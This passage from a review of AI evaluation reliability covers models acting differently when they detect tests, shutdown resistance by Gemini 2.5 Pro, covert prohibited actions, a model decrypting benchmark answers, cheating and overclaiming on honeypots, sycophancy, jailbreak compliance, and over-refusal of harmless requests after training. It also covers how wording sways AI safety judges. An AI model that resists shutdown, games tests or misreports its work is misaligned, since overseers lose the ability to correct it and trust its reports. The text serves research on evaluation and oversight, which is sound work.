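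By telling the agent that someone was measuring its behaviour, the sentence may also have implied that shortcuts were unwelcome, so a model that was only trying to follow the user's wishes might cheat less too. The shutdown experiments raised the same difficulty. A useful control would be a sentence that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark. If it reduced cheating just as much, the model would seem more likely to be following instructions than behaving well because it was being tested.

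Ivanov quotes a test with the same weakness. Testers added false labels to some of GPT-5's tasks, and the model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. GPT-5 rarely mentioned the labels in its final output. The second label is close to an instruction, so the first is better evidence of sensitivity to testing. The first also points to a different problem, because a model that refuses more in a test of dangerous abilities will appear less capable than it is.

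Other researchers edited the model's reasoning and left the prompt unchanged. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which removing the model's thoughts about being tested increased covert behaviour (prohibited actions that the model hides). Inserting such thoughts from its other transcripts reduced it. This is more direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, because the task and instructions stayed the same. But the effect was only partial, and the speaker says the researchers don't fully understand why. A model may also respond differently to edited reasoning than to reasoning it wrote itself.

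### From the test to real use

In these experiments, awareness made models behave better or more cautiously, which would make a test result too optimistic. Awareness can also make a result too pessimistic. In 33% of the DeepMind trials where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. An advance warning reduced the number of failures, but 89% of those that remained included this reasoning. Gemini sometimes treated getting past the shutdown as the puzzle it was supposed to solve. It might have resisted less in a real office, where the shutdown was plainly not a puzzle.

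Awareness of being tested can also raise scores on tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Testers therefore have to establish how awareness affects the results of each test, rather than assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured one.

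Removing the obvious cues from a test doesn't fully solve this either. If a model cheats more without them, the cues mattered, but the edited task may still contain others that nobody noticed, and the failure rate still depends on which tasks the testers chose. Evidence about how a model behaves in real use has to come partly from tasks that nobody built as traps, or honeypots. peralice made a small comparison of this kind. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws it could exploit, and peralice had the impression that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading there about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

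## Are AI judges stable enough to oversee other models?

A safety test can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so developers often have a judge model read them instead. The judge receives the request, the reply and an instruction explaining what counts as harmful, then returns a verdict. The tested model's score is the share of its replies judged harmful. Similar programs review replies in live services and block the harmful ones. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained classifiers that judged replies almost as well from the first third as from the whole.

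The judge's instruction determines what the test measures. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes an experiment with an absurd rule that counted only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied it well, but two specialized safety models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) concludes that a restructured judge prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument. Verdicts naturally change when the rule does, but they can also change when only the wording does.

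### Twelve wordings of one standard

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then graded the same replies under 12 prompts, all of which defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six prompts told the judge to check each reply claim by claim, and the other six asked for a single overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four resulting combinations. The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful.

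| Judge's instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

DeepSeek's spread was 24.2 points, although its replies never changed. Averaged over the six models, the spread was 13.4 points across all 12 prompts and 10.8 points among the three wordings of a single combination of persona and checking method. Wording therefore mattered more than persona or checking method.

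The third wording gave the highest rate for DeepSeek in every row. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter than a "senior AI safety evaluator" did. But the rate also rose without a persona, from 21.1% to 35.1%, when "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" became "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Zhang prints these opening instructions in full but only describes the rest of each prompt, so the cause may be in the text that isn't shown.

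Zhang also tried other judges, and GLM-5 called 14.2% of replies harmful on average, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet. The wording alone could explain the difference, because GLM-5 was given only the third wordings, and Sonnet's own average with those was 17.0%.

### A pass mark of 20%

Suppose a company releases a model only if the judge calls fewer than 20% of its replies harmful. Zhang's figures would give these results:

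| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Prompts under which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 10 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Half of the models pass or fail depending on how the judge's prompt is worded. Adding more requests would not fix this, because with 400 requests the standard error of a 20% rate is already only √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 points, compared with a spread of 24 points. A developer who wanted DeepSeek to pass could pick one of three prompts, all of which use the respectable method of checking claim by claim. Zhang had no human labels, so the data can't show that this choice would be wrong. If every developer had to use the same prompt, their results would be comparable,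 but the pass mark would still be arbitrary.

The order of the models was steadier. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, and the rankings from two prompts differed on fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek was the least safe under every prompt, and MiniMax was the safest or tied for safest. But MiniMax's lead over GPT-4.1 is fragile. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of those two models differed between prompts about half the time. The order of GLM-5 and Sonnet, which ranked in the middle, differed 84% of the time.

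Sensitivity also depended heavily on the subject. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. The zero is weak evidence of stability, because the judge found no harmful replies to harassment requests under any prompt. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test and could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. Without them, that average could have varied by at most about 3.5 points. Results on a test limited to weapons and hacking might therefore vary much less than results on the full test, although individual models could still vary more than the average.

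### Separating wording from chance

A judge can also disagree with itself when nothing changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item with one instruction, with the same instruction again, and with a reworded one, such as "Is the following statement accurate?" in place of "Is this statement factually correct?" The cost of rewording is then

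cost = agreement between identical runs − agreement between wordings

| Task | Possible answers | Average cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 2 | 7.4 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 2 | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two replies | 2 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 |

Most of the extra instability on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives judges more scores to switch between. Because models from the same company probably behave similarly, Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by company. In that analysis, the extra instability clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful, only for coherence and factual accuracy. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were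 equivalent.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. At a temperature of one, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these reversals reflect position bias. It also deliberately used pairs that were close in quality, which makes this a hard test.

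Asking an AI judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict helps less than its average instability suggests. On average, a verdict differed from the judge's usual one 13.6% of the time. If that rate were the same for every question, the majority of three votes would match the usual verdict 95% of the time. In practice, reaching 95% took 11 votes, because the instability was concentrated in about half of the questions. Those questions needed 15 votes to reach even 90%.

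Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness but leaves the effect of wording in place. Zhang's judge ran at zero throughout. A noisy judge can appear less sensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that did not let them set the temperature, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between these two rates, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, though the judge had become much less reliable.

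Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied the same correction to safety verdicts. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent had done and decided whether it broke a written policy. Three people certified that each rewritten policy kept the original meaning. For four small judges, rewriting the policy changed 1.1 to 7.6% more verdicts than rerunning the original did. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed the most verdicts for three of them, up to 9.1%. On 200 records, rewriting changed no more verdicts than rerunning did for a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

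In Weng and colleagues' tests, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These judges therefore did follow the policy's content, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes of policy.

Other judges may follow the grading criterion less well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which a small model reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of replies and 32% for another. A reversed criterion doesn't always require the opposite verdict, since a reply may give neither good nor bad advice, but that seems unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

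### Matching an answer or applying a standard

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Hua and colleagues that a judge model makes benchmark scores more stable. This is probably because their judge only had to check replies against known answers, while Zhang's judge had to decide how much detail makes a reply "actionable", or whether a paraphrase of someone's lyrics does harm. A vague standard leaves more borderline cases, where a small change in wording can change the judge's verdict.

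Several findings support this. Copyright, where the meaning of harm is most open to dispute, was by far the most sensitive category in Zhang's study. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that giving 11 judges a reference answer raised average agreement between them from 76.6% to 81.4%. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that judges did best where people agreed. When all five human raters gave the same label, a judge choosing between two labels matched it 93% of the time.

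A reference answer helps a judge only if the rule for comparing answers with it is clear. In Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judges compared answers with a reference under four sets of instructions. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, every judge's accuracy stayed between 93% and 98.5%. When the judge had to notice that a correct answer was incomplete, GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 93.3% depending on the instructions. The instructions differed in substance, and some never mentioned completeness, so this range shows the effect of vague standards more than of surface wording.

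*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often depart from the reference when it conflicts with what they have learned. An incomplete reference also causes mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges working from references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted only five.

The difference between the tasks probably doesn't explain everything, because the small judges that Weng and colleagues tested also changed their verdicts on clear cases, where the human label was the same under both strict and lenient standards. None of these studies directly tested the effect of a reference by rewording a judge's instructions with and without one for the same replies.

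### People disagree too

Human reviewers also disagree about how many replies are harmful. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 replies. One marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8%). If the highest acceptable rate were 12%, the replies would fail by the first person's labels and pass by the second's. The judge model marked 163. The kappa (agreement beyond chance) between the two people was 0.66, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.83 and 0.67. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 between people on borderline requests. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, though on only 80 samples.

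By this measure, a judge model is an acceptable substitute for one more human reviewer. But two people may disagree because they apply different standards. Zhang's judge was a single model using one written definition, and the share of DeepSeek's responses it rated harmful still varied almost threefold. The closest human comparison would be one reviewer's verdicts under several wordings, which these studies did not collect.

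### Do more judges help?

A panel of judges that votes should cancel out individual mistakes, provided the judges make different ones. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of *n* judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. Human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets in the study.

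*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlations among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies.

| Panel and task | Correlation of errors | Worth in votes | Average judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| 3 leading judges, general replies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
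| 3 leading judges, safety | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| 11 mixed judges, safety | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

On safety, the three leading judges did no better when they voted together than they did individually on average. Adding weaker open models made the judges' errors more varied, but the mixed panel of 11 only matched the average leading judge. The safety test had 300 items, so differences of three points could be due to chance.

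Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel. But the best judge was a Qwen model on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a tester would not know in advance which to choose.

Panels of judges may reduce sensitivity to wording more than they reduce shared misjudgements. Weng and colleagues found that when a policy was rewritten, different judges changed their verdicts on largely different cases, and voting can remove errors of this kind. Averaging over several prompts should help for the same reason, but the result still depends on which prompts the tester includes. For example, DeepSeek's harmful rate averages 26% over all 12 of Zhang's prompts, 19% over the four second wordings and 36% over the four third wordings.

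Neither method shows which of those figures is closest to the truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted labels, to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For a category like copyright, people would first have to agree on what the labels should be.

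## Can models be made less sensitive?

The aim is to stop a model from responding to irrelevant edits without weakening its response to relevant ones. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would have a spread and a flip rate of zero, but it would be useless. In the GPT-2 example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" has to move the gap between the two names by about 7 logits. Halving the effect of every edit would reduce the damage from deleting a stray "and", but changing the name would then leave the two names tied. Models already react too weakly to words such as "not", and reducing their sensitivity to every edit would make that worse.

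A fair test of any method for reducing sensitivity should therefore measure both how many unwanted output changes it removes and how many wanted ones it keeps. The test should also include kinds of prompt edits that the model wasn't trained on.

### Training a model on its own answers

Consistency training trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original. Unlike most defences against adversarial suffixes, it changes the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A sycophantic model tends to agree with opinions the user has stated. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, so that the model answers what it would normally refuse.

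One version of the method matches the model's outputs:

1. Give the current model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its answer.
2. Make an altered copy, for instance by adding that the user likes answer A, where A is wrong.
3. Train the model to write the recorded answer when it receives the altered copy.

Nobody has to write the answers by hand, and they are as good as the current model can produce. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, on old answers from GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. But the method assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts, since otherwise the training would spread bad behaviour to the altered ones. For the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when clean but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt.

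The other version matches the model's internal activations. The clean and altered prompts usually end with the same tokens, such as those of the question itself. At each of these tokens, and in every layer, training reduces

loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h(altered) is the vector that the model being trained produces for the altered prompt, and h₀(clean) is the original model's vector for the clean one. The earlier tokens are left out because training at every position was unstable.

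### Gains and costs on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The table shows the results with the model's reasoning step turned off. The first two rows come from training against sycophancy and the other four from separate training against jailbreaks.

| Measure | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
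| Complied with jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complied with jailbreaks (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching outputs was by far the better defence against jailbreaks, but it made the model refuse 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. These requests resemble harmful ones in style, so the model seems to have partly learned to react to style. Each harmless set has only about 100 prompts. They were all chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect mixing in harmless examples during training would help, but they didn't test this.

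On sycophancy, Gemini had little room to improve, and its gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, improved more. Its score rose from 70% to 80% with matched outputs and to 82% with matched activations, and it lost no accuracy on ordinary questions.

The training also reduced sycophancy on new questions, but the altered prompts still contained a user's suggestion. The jailbreak tests mixed wrappers used in training with new ones, so the averages don't show how well the training works on new wrappers alone. In Gemma 3 4B, training the model to give matching outputs for the original and altered prompts reduced sycophancy, even though the internal vectors for the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore become less sensitive without being trained to make those vectors more similar.

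### Four methods on five models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more versions. One matches the attention weights, and the other matches the activity inside the feed-forward blocks. They trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and measured how much a user's suggestion sways a multiple-choice answer:

bias = P(suggested answer | suggestion) − P(suggested answer | no suggestion)

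The table gives averages over the five models. In the separate sycophancy test, 50% means no sycophancy.

| What the training matched | Bias on held-out prompts, in points | Separate sycophancy test | Compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9 | 90% | 27% |
| Outputs | 23.6 | 79% | 28% |
| Activations between layers | 1.1 | 80% | not tested |
| Attention weights | 0.5 | 84% | 23% |
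| Feed-forward activity | 5.9 | 84% | 29% |

Matching attention or activations almost eliminated the bias on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two points. But the same models remained very sycophantic on the separate test. The 79% for matched outputs comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92% to 46%, while the other four models hardly changed.

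Gautam and colleagues found that matching outputs had no effect on jailbreaks on average, although it had worked best for Irpan and colleagues. On ClearHarm with Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues cut compliance from 76% to 11%, while in Gautam and colleagues' test it went from 49% to 51%. The teams used different jailbreaks and training settings, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on these choices. Matching attention helped both Gemma models but raised compliance in Qwen3-4B, the safest of the five models, from 4% to 25%.

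Training against one fault can also make another worse. Gemma 3 27B tends to write replies that read as distressed after users repeatedly reject its answers. Training it to match its calm replies largely stopped this but raised its compliance with jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Staying calm and continuing to engage is a good response to rejection, but a model should refuse a request for a weapon.

The same training had opposite effects depending on where biographical facts appeared in the prompt. The researchers added facts about figures such as Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt that person's views. When the facts came before the question, the training raised the average safety score of the answers from 53 to 63 out of 100. When they came after the question, it lowered the score from 78 to 48.

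### Fine-tuning with a single instruction

Developers often fine-tune a model for one task with one fixed instruction, without considering prompt sensitivity. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested whether this still makes the model less sensitive to rewording. Choi trained three Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using either a short instruction or one that defined relevance in detail. The models then ranked search results using ten paraphrased instructions that were not included in training. The table shows the standard deviation of the ranking score across the paraphrases, in points out of 100.

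| Model | Before | After short instruction | After detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Sensitivity fell by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models. The largest model was already fairly steady, and its change in sensitivity was not distinguishable from chance after training on either instruction, but the difference between the two instructions was distinguishable from chance. After training on the detailed instruction, this model did worst with a one-line paraphrase, scoring 69.0, compared with 72.7 after training on the short instruction. It may have come to rely on details that the one-line version leaves out. A Gemma model showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and a Mistral model showed none.

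The measured effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the scoring method. On a shopping task, fine-tuning appeared to make Qwen3-8B more sensitive when the model wrote its answer, but not when a program compared the probabilities of the two labels. All the new paraphrases described the task that the model had been trained on, so these results are weak evidence about other tasks or other kinds of edit.

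### When wordings pull in different directions

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports a harder test, in which Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several templates, and then tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks and templates were all new to the models.

Training adjusts each parameter according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. If one training step includes several templates for the same example, the usual method averages their gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pulled in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging lost about a fifth of the gradient's size. A method called Prompt-TIES tries to avoid this loss:

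1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template and discard the smallest fifth of its values.
2. For each parameter, add up the pulls in each direction and choose the stronger direction.
3. Average only the values that point that way.

If three templates produce gradients of +3, +2 and −2 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 1, while Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of discarding the smallest ones. Both methods must store one gradient per template in memory.

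The main measure is the variance in each example's score across templates, counting only examples that the model solves with at least one template. In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the new methods roughly halved this variance, to about 0.06. If every score were either right or wrong, two templates would then disagree on about one in eight of these examples. Only the 1-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy. In two models with 8 billion parameters, where training changed only a small set of added parameters, the new methods had no advantage.

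Some of the improvement may come from examples that the model now gets wrong with every template. Those examples drop out of the measure, so changing an unstable answer to a consistently wrong one counts as an improvement. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples. Prompt-TIES made the answers identical across templates in four of them, and one of the six was wrong with every template.

Two alternative methods transferred poorly. A penalty for differing outputs made the Llama models more consistent on familiar templates, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Another penalty made the internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar but did not make the two small models more consistent. Simply mixing all the templates in random order gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 34 to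 57% of the average score. The thesis did not test typing errors.

### What users and developers can do

Stating the task and the answer format is the remedy that needs the least extra computation, only a few more tokens per request. It removed most of the variation in the multiple-choice tests by Pecher and colleagues. The more explicit prompts that Xie and colleagues tested lowered the standard deviation of the grades by 23 to 53% across six kinds of task. Average grades rose in four of them, for example from 73.5 to 80.3 on logic puzzles, but fell slightly on health questions (from 83.5 to 81.5) and in creative writing. Having a program rewrite each prompt adds at least one model call.

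Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each paraphrase independently produces the usual one with a fixed probability. The table shows how often two attempts with fresh paraphrases would disagree.

| Chance of the usual answer | One paraphrase each | Majority of five each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
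| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 55% | 50% | 48% |

Voting across five paraphrases of a prompt takes five times as much computing and barely helps when the answers are nearly tied. It also can't correct an answer that is usually wrong. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, using each question's most common grade across wordings hardly changed GPT-3.5's accuracy. Results can be better when the prompts differ more, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a 2022 method in which a combination of imperfect prompts beat a single hand-tuned one.

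The thesis also describes a correction that takes less computation, for models whose output probabilities are available. The developer runs the prompt with "N/A" in place of the question to see which answers the model favours even without a question, then adjusts the probabilities to cancel that preference. This takes one extra run, which the developer has to repeat whenever the prompt changes.

Developers can also test every prompt change before release, which might have caught the instructions that changed Grok's behaviour in July 2025. A simple test is to run the old prompt twice, as a baseline, and the new prompt once on the same inputs. With 300 inputs, that takes 900 requests. If the new prompt causes no serious failure on any of the 300 inputs, its true failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 1%. The test would cost about $2 at the average price Bakshi, Bose and colleagues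 (2026) paid for short requests to seven models in *Same Person, Different Advice*. Long agent tasks would cost far more. It is hard to say how many bad releases such tests prevent.

### One changed answer about risk

Bakshi and colleagues studied an edit that should have some effect. They gave seven models from five companies 800 household profiles and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. The profiles came from a US survey in which the same people chose, in 2007 and again in 2009, one of four statements about their willingness to take financial risks. Each model saw every profile twice, once with the person's 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and nothing else changed.

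The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness explains little of the shift.

Advice should follow a client's attitude to risk, but the answer is a noisy measure of it. In the full survey panel, 41% of people chose a different statement the second time. Classical test theory, a branch of statistics, gives the weight that a changed answer deserves:

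weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Here ρ is the correlation between the two answers, and R² is the share of their variation that the other facts in the profile predict. A one-level change should therefore move the estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level. This calculation applies the same standard of proportion as before, but uses measured numbers instead of a reader's judgment.

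By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. That figure assumes that a model responds fully to a client's attitude when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable. It also treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, though the financial crisis probably changed some people's minds. If the answers were much more reliable than measured, with a correlation of 0.8, the excess would nearly vanish for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and shrink to 1.3 to 1.5 times for the other models.

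### Asking the client

The researchers first tried telling the models in the prompt that about four in ten people later choose a different statement. This reduced the swings, but it also overrode the preferences of cautious clients. For people who had refused all financial risk, the recommended share of assets in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

A second remedy was to ask the client. In a scripted test on 200 of the households, the prompt showed the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. When asked about the difference, the client said either that the new answer was a mistake or that the change was deliberate. The table shows averages over the seven models.

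| What the model received | Unwarranted swing after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| A note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The note roughly halved both the unwarranted swing and the response to deliberate changes, while the question removed nearly all of the unwarranted swing and preserved the response to deliberate changes. Without the client's reply, the prompt is identical in both cases, so training can't teach a model to tell them apart. The model needs the information in the reply. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation.

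The script made this easier than giving real advice. The client always replied clearly, and the researchers supplied the question, so the models did not have to detect when a question was needed. Real clients may not know which of their two answers is right. Asking adds one short exchange, and an adviser needs to do it only when a client's answer has changed or conflicts with the other facts.
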